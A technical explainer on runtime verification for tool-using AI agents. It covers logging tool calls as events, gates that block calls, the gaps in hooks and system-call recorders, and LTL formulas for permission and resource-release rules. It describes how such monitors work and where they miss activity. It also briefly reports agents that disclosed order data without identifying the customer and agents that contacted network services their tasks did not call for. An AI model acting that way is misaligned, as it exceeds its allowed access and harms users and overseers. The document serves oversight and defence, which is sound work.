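# Specifying and monitoring permission and resource-release rules for tool-using AI agents

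## What the rules say and what a monitor does

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out actions for it, such as reading a file, querying a database or starting a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). The order of these actions often matters, and two kinds of rule govern it. A permission rule allows an action only if certain events have, or have not, happened before it. For example, a customer-service agent should identify the customer before it opens the customer's orders. A release rule requires an agent to later release whatever it acquires, such as a lock on a shared file. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that uses programs to check such rules against a running system or its log.

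### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, divide the rest of the agent into a tool runner, which executes calls and holds the state of the tools, and a runtime, which carries text between the model and the tool runner. Together these two make up the host program. A session then runs as follows:

1. The runtime sends a prompt to the model, and the model returns text.
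2. The runtime searches the text for a tool call, meaning the name of a tool with its arguments, and passes the call to the tool runner.
3. The tool runner executes the call. A file opens, a payment goes out, a sandbox starts.
4. The runtime adds the tool's output to the prompt and returns to step 1.
5. If the model returns text without a tool call, the runtime shows that text to the user and the session ends.

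Only step 3 changes anything outside the conversation. Between steps 2 and 3 the call exists only as text, so a check at that point can still stop it. Whether the session ends in step 5 depends only on whether the model makes a tool call. In the plain loop, the session therefore ends normally even if the model writes its final answer with three files still open.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for scoring sequences of tool calls, traces this way of working to ReAct, a 2023 method. Models have changed a great deal since then, but an outside checker still has the same material to work with. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists this material as user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. Its monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. A checker also cannot assume that the model's text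 is true. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model saying it has approval is not evidence that it does.

### Events, traces, monitors and verdicts

Suppose agent A opens a file f1, reads it and closes it, and the host program writes down three lines:

```
acquire(A, f1)
read(A, f1)
release(A, f1)
```

Each line is an event, a recorded action with its data. The first line means that A obtained f1, not just that A asked for it. Ferrando separates requests from completed effects because a request that the host program refused belongs in the audit history but changed nothing in the world.

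*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, uses "event" more broadly, for any observation about a system, and treats choosing the events as part of writing the specification. A log that records only openings and closings can't be used to answer questions about reading. The paper also splits something that lasts into a start event and an end event, as acquire and release do for the period when A holds f1.

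A trace is a finite sequence of events, and a log is a stored trace. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a trace and yields a verdict. Ferrando formalizes a monitor as a set of states, a starting state, a function that maps the current state and next event to a new state, and a function that assigns a verdict to each state. A monitor that checks whether f1 is closed needs only two states, "A holds f1" and "A does not hold f1", and doesn't need to store the rest of the log. The same monitor can run online, processing each event while the agent works, or offline over a log, when it is too late to prevent anything in that run.

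A monitor needs a third verdict besides true and false. After the first line above, A has opened f1 and not closed it. Reporting a violation would be premature because A may close f1 next, and reporting success would be wrong because f1 is still open. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) therefore uses three verdicts: true if every continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Only an inconclusive verdict can change as the trace continues.

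Leucker and Schallhart derive this from two requirements for a monitor. Impartiality means the monitor must not return true or false while some continuation could still overturn that verdict. Anticipation means it must return the verdict as soon as all continuations would lead to the same one. The table applies both requirements to the file, with one permission rule and one release rule.

| Latest event | "A reads f1 only after acquiring it" | "If A acquires f1, A later releases it" |
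|---|---|---|
| none yet | provisional | provisional, nothing owed |
| acquire(A, f1) | satisfied, final | provisional, one release owed |
| read(A, f1) | satisfied, final | provisional, one release owed |
| release(A, f1) | satisfied, final | provisional, nothing owed |

The permission rule is permanently satisfied at the first event, because it requires only an earlier acquisition and no later event can undo that. If the trace had begun with read(A, f1), the verdict would have been a final violation at that event. Under a stricter rule, which lets A read f1 only while it holds f1, the verdict would stay provisional through the whole table, since A could still read f1 after closing it. It would become a final violation at the event that broke the rule.

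The monitor cannot give a final verdict in the release column until the session ends. Even after the last line, A may open f1 again and leave it open. A may also still release the file after holding it for any length of time. This is an example of the general difference between safety and liveness properties. Once the session ends, no more events can follow, so any required release that has not happened is a violation.

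### Looking back and looking forward

Both kinds of rule are much older than language models. Matthew Dwyer's catalogue of common temporal specifications has an entry for each. *Precedence Property Pattern* covers pairs of events in which the first is a precondition for the second, as when a system grants a resource only in response to a request. *Response Property Pattern* covers pairs in which the first event must be followed by the second.

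The rule that every acquisition must have a later release is easy to confuse with the rule that A may release only what it has acquired, because both connect an earlier event with a later one. A log that contains only release(A, f1) satisfies the first rule, since it contains no acquisition, but breaks the second. A log that contains only acquire(A, f1) breaks the first rule and satisfies the second.

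In the specification language of Kamath and colleagues the two kinds look almost alike. With the variables renamed, their file examples read:

```
Before(read(file = x), True, open(file = y), x == y)
After(open(file = x), True, close(file = y), x == y)
```

The first argument names the call that triggers the rule, the second sets a condition on that call (here none), the third names the call that the rule requires, and the last links the two calls, so that opening one file does not permit reading another. The two rules differ by only one word, but they work very differently in operation, because at the moment of a tool call a monitor can check earlier calls but not future ones.

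Kamath and colleagues describe a test case in which an agent violated the permission rule. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to check the first one's output. When a customer asked to return a camera, the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed the details without identifying the customer first. The lookup call had a valid name and arguments, but the required identification was missing. This was already clear from the trace when the model proposed the call, so a gate, meaning a monitor that sees a call before it runs and can block it, could have blocked the lookup. That would have prevented the violation and still let the agent identify the customer and try again.

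A gate cannot enforce a release rule by blocking a call, because the violation is the absence of a call. The model can still close f1 after any call it does propose, such as reading a second file or sending an email. The host program can first detect a violation at the end of the session, which is where Kamath and colleagues put their check. When the model returns text without a tool call, their system adds an end marker to the trace and tests whether the trace may stop at that point. If it may not, the session terminates with an error status, which is useful to whoever reads the log but does not close the file.

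A gate can act earlier to encourage release, for instance by refusing every new acquisition while A still holds f1. This permission rule supports the release rule but leaves the release itself to the agent. The two kinds of rule can also conflict. For example, if closing a shared document needs an approval that the agent lacks, the gate refuses the releasing call, and enforcing the permission rule causes the leak. Anyone who writes both kinds of rule for the same resource should check that the holder is always permitted to make the releasing call.

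### Where ordinary safeguards stop

Programmers have long had good ways to make sure files get closed. In Python, a `with` block closes a file when execution leaves the block, even after an error, and C++ destructors do the same. If a process exits with files open, the operating system closes them. For many tools, these mechanisms are enough. A tool that opens, reads and closes a file within one call leaves nothing to release afterward, and this design is better than a monitor wherever it is possible.

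A `with` block inside the tool's code can't manage a resource that has to last from one call to the next, because the block ends when the call returns, before the model has seen the result. A browser session or a database transaction must stay open through many turns of the loop, and the model picks those turns as it goes, so no block in the source code can match the period when the resource is needed. The host program could wrap the entire session in one block, but the agent would then hold every lock until its last answer, which may be hours after it stopped needing the lock, while other agents wait.

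Clean-up at process exit has a different gap, since it releases only what the machine's operating system controls. If the host program stops, a sandbox rented from a cloud provider may keep running and costing money, and a borrowed access token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it. Some services tie a lock to a network connection and drop the lock when the connection breaks, but an agent's designer cannot assume that every service does. Delegation widens the gap. Ferrando notes that a task handed to another agent may continue outside the local runtime, and that receiving status updates gives no control over the remote agent.

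Such resources usually have a releasing tool, which runs in the agent loop only if the model proposes the call. Sometimes the model does not propose it, or the surrounding software fails to clean up. *AgentRM* (She, 2026), for example, cites a bug report about subagents that still held their execution slots more than eleven minutes after finishing their tasks.

### Between testing and proof

Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an automatic method of proof. Its name comes from a workshop founded in 2001, which became an annual conference in 2010, though Bartocci and colleagues stress that other communities had studied monitoring long before under other names. Dagstuhl's *Runtime Verification* (2007), the summary of a seminar of thirty researchers, lists program monitoring, dynamic program analysis and runtime analysis among these names. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart described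 software services as autonomous agents bound by contracts, whose joint behaviour is almost impossible to analyse before execution. This description also fits agents built on language models, though Leucker and Schallhart did not have them in mind.

Model checking establishes whether all possible runs of a system model satisfy a rule. Runtime verification checks only the run that happened, which is computationally far easier. Leucker and Schallhart note that, for nondeterministic finite automata, testing whether all of one automaton's traces belong to another's is PSPACE-complete, while testing a single trace is NLOGSPACE-complete. Roughly, the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the automaton in the first case and logarithmically in the second.

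A proof about all runs requires a description of everything the system might do, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model that chooses its own tool calls. For agents, this is a bigger obstacle than the effort verification takes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes such verification as currently impractical for whole pipelines that contain a language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement to it rather than a replacement. A monitor needs only the events, not a description of the model's inner workings.

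Monitoring is more like testing. A tester picks inputs, runs the system and compares the output with the correct output. A monitor also makes this comparison, but the system's users supply the inputs. Leucker and Schallhart call this passive testing, or "testing forever" if the monitor stays in the finished product.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports a small experiment that illustrates why a team might keep a monitor running after testing. It used a demonstration from Google's Agent Development Kit in which a main agent answers weather questions and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule required every transfer to the greeting agent to be followed directly by a call to its hello tool and then by a transfer back. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, ten runs of a two-line script broke no rules. With a small Llama 3.2 model in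 the greeting and farewell roles, runs of the same script sometimes broke a rule. Ten runs are few and the task is trivial, but a team that had tested the first configuration, removed the monitor and later switched to cheaper models would have had no warning of these violations.

Sánchez and Schneider (2019) describe runtime verification as giving up completeness in order to apply more widely. Finding no violation in one run is no evidence about paths the agent did not take, and a monitor cannot detect a rare failure until it happens.

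A monitor's verdict is based on the trace of a run, which may be a poor record of what happened. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The recordings rarely contained approvals, so the rules mostly flagged risky types of action, whether or not anyone had approved them.

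## Recording tool calls as events

A monitor cannot check a rule about approvals if the recording omits them, as most of the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues replayed did. So the builder of the host program has to decide what to log before anyone writes a rule. The log below is the example from here on. Two agents, A and B, run under one host program, and the number before each event is the time in seconds.

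```
 0  start(A)
 1  start(B)
 2  open(A, f1)
 3  lock(A, L1)
 5  open(A, f2)
 8  close(A, f1)
 9  lock(B, L1)     refused
12  unlock(A, L1)
13  lock(B, L1)
20  grant(A, c7)
22  use(A, c7)
30  end(A)
```

Here f1 and f2 are files, L1 is a lock that only one agent may hold at a time, and c7 is a borrowed credential, such as an access token. Opening, locking and granting acquire a resource, and closing and unlocking release it. Revoking c7 would also release it, but the log contains no revoke event. A ends at second 30 without having released f2 or c7. B holds L1 and has not ended.

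### Where to record

A program can record a tool call just before the tool runs, just after it returns, in the operating system, or at the remote service the tool contacts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows recording before and after the call through hooks, which Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes as commands, web endpoints or other handlers that run at fixed moments. A PreToolUse hook runs before a call and can block it. PostToolUse runs after a call succeeds, PostToolUseFailure after one fails, and PermissionDenied when the automatic permission mode refuses a call. A tool hook receives the tool's name and arguments as structured data.

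A log built only from PreToolUse events includes calls that a gate later blocked or that failed, because each event is recorded before the outcome is known. PostToolUse events cover only successful calls, which suits rules about who holds which resource, but a log built only from them omits any call during which the whole program terminated. A recorder should therefore write an event before and after each call and link the two with an identifier.

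In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) turn this into a requirement on traces. Agentao is a runtime for tool-using agents. Every executed call should leave a permission decision in the trace, then a start, then a completion or failure. A denied or cancelled call should leave a decision and a cancelled outcome, never a success. This makes gaps easy to find, because a start without an outcome means that the call was still running when the log stopped or that the recorder lost an event. The paper gives no measurements, so it is unknown how reliably Agentao's traces meet the requirement.

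A program can record a tool call before it runs and still be unable to stop it. Ferrando's AgenticRV, a Python package that connects monitors to agents, separates decision events, which hold an operation until the monitors respond, from observation events, which only report it. Its adapter for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools, turns MCP activity into events and can either hold each call or only report it. In LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps, AgenticRV can hold a guarded tool call but can only observe completions and errors. Storing the event type in the log helps an auditor who finds a forbidden call determine whether the monitors allowed it or it was only reported to them.

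### What to write in each event

In Ferrando's model an event has an identifier, a source adapter, a kind, a timestamp and an open set of data. B's refused request could look like this:

```
identifier: 7
source:     mcp
kind:       lock
time:       9
data:       agent = B, resource = L1, call = 31, outcome = refused
```

Jin and colleagues use similar events, each with a kind, session, turn, time and payload. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, sketches a fuller record that also links each call to the agent's plan, the credential used and the policy version that authorized the call. An investigator could then find every call that used c7 in a session.

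Extra fields cost storage and expose private data, so it helps to have a test for what a rule needs. Ferrando supplies one. Let obs be the function that cuts a full trace down to what the monitor receives, and let b be the correct answer to the question the monitor is meant to settle. An exact monitor is possible if and only if, for all traces t1 and t2 that can occur:

```
obs(t1) = obs(t2)  implies  b(t1) = b(t2)
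```

If two traces need different answers, the events the monitor receives must differ. The events therefore need the outcome field. Without it, a trace in which B obtains L1 while A holds it looks identical to one in which the lock service refuses B, though only the first breaks the rule. The events can leave out the text of f1 because no rule about opening and closing depends on it.

Ferrando also tested the effect of missing fields. An agent had to obtain approval for an incident in LangGraph before it sent a report on that incident through MCP. Seven scripted paths contained six unsafe reporting requests and two safe ones. With events from both sources, labelled by incident, the monitors blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the two safe ones. Without the incident label, they let through a report on one incident after approval for another. With only MCP events, the monitors received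 no approvals, so they blocked both safe reports.

Filtering out whole events can also change a verdict. In another of his experiments, a repair needed an approval no more than six monitor steps old. Filtering out diagnostic events reduces the number of steps between the approval and the repair, so a stale approval looks fresh. Rules that use the timestamp don't have this problem, which is one reason to keep seconds in the example log.

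That experiment ran two monitors on one stream of events from an agent that repairs incidents and reports on them. A temporal monitor, built with the Reelay tool, checked approvals and checkpoints, and an ordinary program checked each report's destination and text. The scripted paths contained 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. All six unsafe requests went through with no monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. No configuration blocked a safe request. This is good evidence that one event format can work for very different monitors. The experiment doesn't estimate how often real agents make unsafe requests, because scripts chose the actions and only four demonstration runs used a language model.

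The machinery adds little time to each tool call. A guarded call took about 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, although these monitors returned immediately and did no real checking.

Many teams already collect traces through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation from start to finish as a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for model calls, which either generate a response or request a tool call, so this span doesn't show that the tool ran. Tool execution has its own span type, `execute_tool`. The companion *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents and may also apply to operations that a framework performs locally.

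These conventions still change often. Greptime (2026), a vendor's history of them, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a renamed field for the model's provider, and gives their status in May 2026 as "Development". Translating spans into your own event names when they are recorded is safer, because a renamed field then breaks one adapter instead of every rule that uses it.

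### Refused, failed and unknown

Suppose the recorder drops the word "refused" at second 9, so the log shows B obtaining the lock. The table compares who holds L1 according to each version of the log.

| Second | Refusal recorded | Refusal recorded as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A |
| 9 | A | A and B |
| 12 | nobody | B |
| 13 | B | B, counted twice |

A monitor for the rule "at most one agent holds L1 at a time" now reports a violation at second 9. The verdict is final, but it is a false alarm because the lock service correctly denied B's request. The mistake also affects checking of the release rule. If the monitor counts acquisitions, it records two for B, and after B's single unlock it would still require another release that B has no reason to make.

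This mistake is easy to make with hooks. If a lock tool returns normally with the text "L1 is in use", a PostToolUse hook runs because the call succeeded, but B doesn't have the lock. The recorder therefore has to check the reply as well as the call's status.

A shell command can acquire a resource even when its call is marked as an error. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a shell tool that marks a call as an error whenever the command returns a non-zero exit code. If a script takes a lock and then fails on its next line, it returns such a code but leaves the lock in place. The outcome field should therefore record what happened to the resource, which the call's error status may not show.

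Sometimes nobody can tell whether a call took effect. The same shell tool kills a command after a time limit, 120 seconds by default, and returns whatever output it has. If the command had just asked a cloud provider for a sandbox, the sandbox may or may not exist. The outcome should then be recorded as "unknown". For a release rule, the cautious reading is that the agent holds the sandbox until someone checks. For a permission rule that requires an earlier approval, an approval with an unknown outcome should count as missing.

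A rule about holding resources should skip refused requests in the log. Ferrando shows that when refused requests count, a monitor for "nobody ever makes an unapproved request" reports a violation forever after one blocked attempt, and a gate that relies on it will refuse valid requests too.

Even if every outcome is recorded correctly, the record can show two agents holding L1 at once if the events are in the wrong order. AgenticRV orders events by arrival time and assumes one central collector. If A and B run on different machines, B's lock from second 13 may arrive before A's unlock from second 12. Sorting by timestamp helps only if the two clocks agree to within a second. The lock service controls who gets L1 and when, so if its replies include a sequence number, the recorder should keep it.

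### One name for each resource

An agent may open `notes.txt` and close `./notes.txt`, or reach a file through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another path. If the log copies paths from the tool's arguments, the monitor will report one file that nobody closed and another that nobody opened. The tool runner can prevent this by converting each path to an absolute one and following any links. It has to do this when it opens the file, because the same path may later point to a different file.

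Even a full path doesn't reliably identify a file that has two names or is renamed while open. On Linux, each file has an inode, the file system's record of the file, which stays the same under every name. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attaches its tracking marks to inodes inside the operating system's kernel. In the paper's test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it under the new name. The mark survived in all 30 runs with each of two designs on two kinds of processor.

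The marks disappear when the kernel drops the inode from memory or the machine restarts. File systems reuse inode numbers after a deletion, and operating systems reuse process IDs, so a stored log needs to record a timestamp or counter with each number.

Recording the file's name may not be enough to match each release to its acquisition. If A opens f1 twice and closes it once, f1 is still open. This doesn't happen in the example log because A opens each file once, but a general recorder should number every acquisition and repeat that number in the matching release. For a rented sandbox, the provider's identifier can serve as the number. A credential needs a harmless label such as c7, since anyone who can read the log could use the secret if it were recorded there.

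Agents need distinct names for the same reason. Anthropic documents an `agent_id` field that accompanies each tool call by a subagent. If B were a subagent of A and the recorder kept only the session's name, L1 would seem to pass from an agent to itself, and a reader could not tell from the log which of the two still has it.

### Who records the end

A monitor can report a missing release by A only once it receives end(A), so if that event is lost, the monitor misses all of A's leaks. Claude Code runs a SessionEnd hook when a session terminates, with a reason such as "logout" or "other". Its Stop event fires whenever Claude finishes responding, so a recorder that wrote end(A) at every Stop would make the monitor report a leak for each file that stays open between turns.

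A hook of this kind is run by the program whose end it reports, so it won't run if the operating system kills Claude Code or the machine loses power. A separate process has to write the event instead. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement. Inside a small virtual machine, a manager program starts the agent, sets a time limit for each step, and collects the evidence even if the agent fails or runs out of time. An orchestrator outside the virtual machine enforces an overall time limit and shuts the machine down whatever state it is in. The manager could write end(A) with the reason "crashed", and the orchestrator could write it if the manager failed too.

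Events can also come from the kernel. Agent-Warden receives one whenever a process exits, so the agent program does not have to report the exit. But one process may serve several sessions, and a user may resume a session in a new process, so someone still has to work out which processes belong to which sessions.

When the host program restarts after a power failure, it can repair the log by appending an end event with the reason "lost" for every start event that has no end. This works only for events that reached the disk. In Ferrando's measurements, writing audit records added 76 microseconds per operation when the program collected them in a buffer and 86 when it passed each one straight to the operating system. The slower option protects the log if the program crashes, but protecting it against a power failure requires forcing each record onto the disk, which Ferrando did not measure.

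The example log has no end(B), so B may still be working or may have crashed unnoticed at second 14. A supervisor can tell which by checking whether B's process is alive.

### What one tool call can hide

A shell command is one tool call but may start many processes. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that checked a bibliography for invented entries. One action in the agent's own log was a short piece of code, and the system-level record showed that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of publications, to look up seven titles.

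Such hidden activity is sometimes unrelated to the task. Two of the researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests, and they flagged 16 for unrelated activity. In eight of those 16, the agent had contacted a network service that the task did not call for.

The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* does not track which files a command touches, and its description recommends running `git status` afterward. `git status` lists changed files in a code repository but not locks, processes or credentials. The harness also has a rule that the agent must read a file before writing to it, but it records only reads made with the file-reading tool. An agent that read a file through the shell before writing to it could therefore be recorded as breaking the rule even though it had obeyed it.

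Remote services can also create resources that their replies don't list. A request for a test environment may create a machine, a disk and a network address, while the reply names only the machine. If the agent then deletes the machine, the log shows no unreleased resources, but the disk continues to cost money.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent narrower tools. A tool that takes one lock or opens one file produces an event with a clear meaning. But narrower tools make the agent less flexible, and a coding agent can't do much of its work without a shell.

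If the agent must keep the shell, the operating system can supply the missing detail. AgentSpy records system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, for the agent and every process it starts. Bühler and colleagues ran each of twelve tasks ten times with recording and ten times without, and found no significant slowdown. But ten runs per condition can reveal only large effects, and they calculated that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200.

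Monitoring only the agent's own processes misses work that other processes do for it. For example, an agent may schedule a job that the system's scheduler starts hours later, after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier tool that observes an agent's network traffic and kernel activity. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a label and copies it to the processes, files and network connections that the resulting work touches. When the scheduler's process opens a labelled file, the process takes on the label and can be traced to the prompt. Bao and colleagues tested this on two cases and have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing.

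These recorders are particularly weak for checking release rules. Their designers wanted to trace what an agent influenced, and opening a file matters more for that purpose than closing it. AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that act on an already open file without naming it, and closing a file fits that description. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues list closing among the operations they record. This gap matters little for files, because a process's open files close when it exits. It matters much more for L1 and c7 if a remote service manages them, because a system-call log then contains a connection to that service but no record that B asked for a lock and the service refused.

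For remote resources, the best evidence is the service's own list. If the host program tags every resource it creates with the session's name, it can query the service at end(A) for resources that still have that tag.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it still misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | A clear event for each acquisition and release | Side effects inside the tool | Less freedom for the agent |
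| System calls of the agent's processes (Bühler and colleagues) | Programs, files and hosts behind a command | Jobs that other processes start later; meaning of remote requests | No large slowdown found; requires an isolated machine |
| Marks on inodes (Cui and colleagues) | Renamed files, later readers, process exits | Network activity; file access through memory mapping or Linux's io_uring interface | 0.2–3.5% more time on a synthetic workload |
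| Labels on files and connections (Bao and colleagues) | Work that continues after the agent exits | Unknown, since nobody has measured error rates | 4.5–8.0% more time on three tasks |
| Listing by tag at the remote service | Resources that the reply did not name | Resources that the service cannot tag or list | Extra queries and permission to make them |

Narrow tools and a remote listing are probably enough for a team whose agent has no shell. An agent with a shell also needs system-level recording. AgentLoupe's labels are worth their higher overhead mainly where the agent can leave work running after it exits.

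## Writing the rule for one resource

The rule "A must close f2" does not specify a deadline, or whether one close is enough after two opens. Writing the rule as a formula requires deciding both. The formulas below concern one agent and one file, so they use the short names `open`, `close` and `end` for open(A, f2), close(A, f2) and end(A), and `use` for any read or write of f2 by A. Each position in the trace holds exactly one event. For f2, the example log contains `open` at second 5 and `end` at second 30. For f1, it contains `open` at second 2, `close` at second 8 and `end` at second 30.

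### The operators of LTL

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. It adds operators for time to the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→).

| Formula | True at an event if |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next event |
| F p (eventually) | p is true at this event or some later one |
| G p (always) | p is true at this event and every later one |
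| p U q (until) | q is true at this event or some later one, and p is true at every event before that, starting with this one |

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p. For an infinite trace w and a position i in it, Bauer and colleagues define "until" like this:

```
w, i ⊨ p U q   iff   there is a k ≥ i with  w, k ⊨ q
                     and  w, l ⊨ p  for every l with i ≤ l < k
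```

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first event. The release rule is then:

```
G(open → F close)
```

The formula requires every `open` to be followed at some point by a `close`, but it does not count opens and closes. The trace `open`, `open`, `close` satisfies it because the single `close` comes after both opens. A second rule is needed to forbid another `open` before the `close`.

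### Why this rule never gets a verdict

LTL describes infinite traces, but a monitor has only the finite beginning of one. After any such beginning, the whole trace will satisfy the release rule if A closes f2 and never touches it again, and will violate the rule if A opens f2 and never touches it again. Both continuations are always possible, so a finite trace is never enough to determine whether the whole trace satisfies the rule.

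Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions behind this. In the version below, P is a property, σ an infinite trace, and σ[i] its first i events:

```
safety:    if σ violates P, then for some i,
           σ[i] followed by any infinite trace violates P
liveness:  every finite trace has some infinite continuation
           that satisfies P
```

A violation of a safety property, such as "A never uses f2 before opening it", happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterward. A liveness property can still be satisfied no matter what has happened so far. The release rule is what Alpern and Schneider call a "leads-to" property, which requires every event of one type to be followed by an event of another type. They class these properties as liveness.

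A monitor can check some liveness properties. `F open`, meaning "A opens f2 at some point", is a liveness property too, and a monitor can report it as satisfied as soon as A opens the file. Bauer and colleagues call properties like this co-safety properties, because every trace that satisfies one has a finite prefix that proves it. The release rule is harder to monitor because no finite trace can prove that it has been satisfied or violated.

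They call a finite trace a good prefix if it gets the final verdict true, and a bad prefix if it gets the final verdict false. An ugly prefix is inconclusive, and no further events can turn it into a good or bad one, so the monitor might as well stop. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The release rule is not monitorable, because even the empty trace is an ugly prefix for it.

Their method builds a monitor from two automata, one that accepts the infinite traces that satisfy the rule and one that accepts those that violate it. As events arrive, the monitor tracks the states each automaton could be in. If the first automaton can no longer accept any continuation, the verdict is false. If the second can't, the verdict is true. For the release rule, both automata can always accept some continuation, so the monitor simplifies to a single state that always outputs "inconclusive".

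That result is common. Bauer and colleagues got such a one-state monitor for 43 of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the collection behind Dwyer's catalogue (44 by another count in the same paper). The other formulas were all monitorable, and each of their monitors had roughly as many states as its formula had symbols. In the worst case, by contrast, the size of a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

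A monitor can miss violations of a rule even when the rule is "monitorable". *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) starts from the rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, which has the same form and the same problem as the release rule. It then adds a ban on sending a second request before the acknowledgement. The combined rule is monitorable because two requests in a row would violate it permanently, and such a pair could follow any sequence of events. Banning a second open before a close makes the release rule monitorable in the same way. The monitor can then catch double opens, but if A opens f2 once and never closes it, the monitor keeps reporting "inconclusive" and never detects the leak.

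### Adding the end of the session

To catch the leak, the rule has to mention an event that makes it too late to close the file. The end of the session is the natural choice:

```
G(open → (¬end U close))
```

After every `open`, a `close` must occur before `end`. For f2, the trace becomes a bad prefix at second 30. A `close` at second 31 would not help, because `end` would still have come first. A time limit on holding the file would also make a leak detectable in a finite trace, without waiting for the session to end.

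The formula still contains a demand that no monitor can check. If the session never ends and A never closes f2, the trace violates the rule, but no finite part of it shows this. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. Here the two parts are:

```
safety part:    G(open → (¬end W close))
liveness part:  G(open → F close)
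```

W is the "weak until" operator. The formula p W q is true if p U q is true, or if p stays true forever and q never happens. U is called the "strong until" because it requires q to happen eventually.

For this rule alone, the choice between U and W doesn't affect the alarms. Any trace that contains no `end` between an `open` and the following `close` can still satisfy either version, so both have the same bad prefixes. Neither has a good prefix, since an `open` followed by an `end` could always come next. Bauer and colleagues' method would therefore produce the same monitor for both.

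The choice matters for permission rules because `¬use U open` requires A to open the file at some point, so an agent that never needed f2 would violate it. The intended formula is almost certainly `¬use W open`.

The Linux kernel has monitors for rules of this kind. Its developers first specified them only as automata, which for some complex rules turned out complicated, hard to understand and error-prone, so they added LTL. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* page includes this illustration:

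```
RULE = always (ACQUIRE imply ((not KILLED and not CRASHED) until RELEASE))
```

According to the accompanying explanation, after ACQUIRE, "RELEASE must happen before KILLED or CRASHED". The rvgen tool turns such a rule into C code. The documentation does not specify whether `until` is strong or weak, but by the argument above, the monitor would raise the same alarms either way.

The kernel formula has the same shape as the session-end rule but lists two kinds of ending instead of one. Neither is a normal exit, so a program that acquired something and exited normally without releasing it would not trigger the alarm. This would be a serious gap for an agent, since a session can end normally with files still open. The recorder should therefore produce the same `end` event for every kind of ending and keep the reason as data.

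Although A closed f1 at second 8 and its session ended at second 30, the monitor's verdict on f1 remains "inconclusive" because the formula allows another `open` after `end`. The host program prevents this, so whoever reads the verdicts can count an inconclusive verdict at `end` as a pass. The alternative is to write the rule in a logic that allows traces to end.

### LTL on finite traces

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on traces with a last event. "Eventually" then means "at or before the last event". The original release rule, G(open → F close), can then be evaluated, and it is false for f2's two events and true for f1's three. LTLf also underlies Declare, a language of ready-made constraints for business processes. *AgentLTL* modelled its specification language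 on Declare.

Some formulas change meaning between LTL and LTLf. `G F close` requires infinitely many `close` events in LTL, but in LTLf it only requires the last event to be a `close`, because no later event can satisfy `F close` at that point. `X p` ("next `p`") is false at the last event, whatever `p` is, so finite-trace logics often add a weak next operator, which is true there.

A bigger problem is that a log may stop before the session ends. The example log has no `end(B)`, yet B's events violate the release rule for L1 if they are checked as a finished trace. The `end` event is still useful in LTLf because it distinguishes a leak from a log that stops early.

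While a session runs, a monitor needs more than two verdicts, and adding a single "inconclusive" verdict is still too coarse. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, following earlier work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. The table shows these four verdicts for the session-end rule.

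| Verdict | Would the trace pass if it stopped here? | Can later events change that? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently satisfied | yes | yes | f1 after second 8 |
| Currently violated | no | yes | f2 after second 5 |
| Permanently violated | no | no | f2 after second 30 |
| Permanently satisfied | yes | no | never for this rule; `¬use W open` after the first `open` |

A release rule is normally "currently violated" while a file is in use, so that verdict should not set off an alarm. It is useful because it lets someone list, at any moment, what an agent still has to release. Falcone and colleagues propose a different definition of monitorability that suits these verdicts. They call a rule monitorable if finite traces that satisfy it never get the same verdict as finite traces that violate it. With four verdicts, every rule that LTL can express is monitorable in this sense, including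 the original release rule, but with three, only safety properties and what Bauer and colleagues call co-safety properties are.

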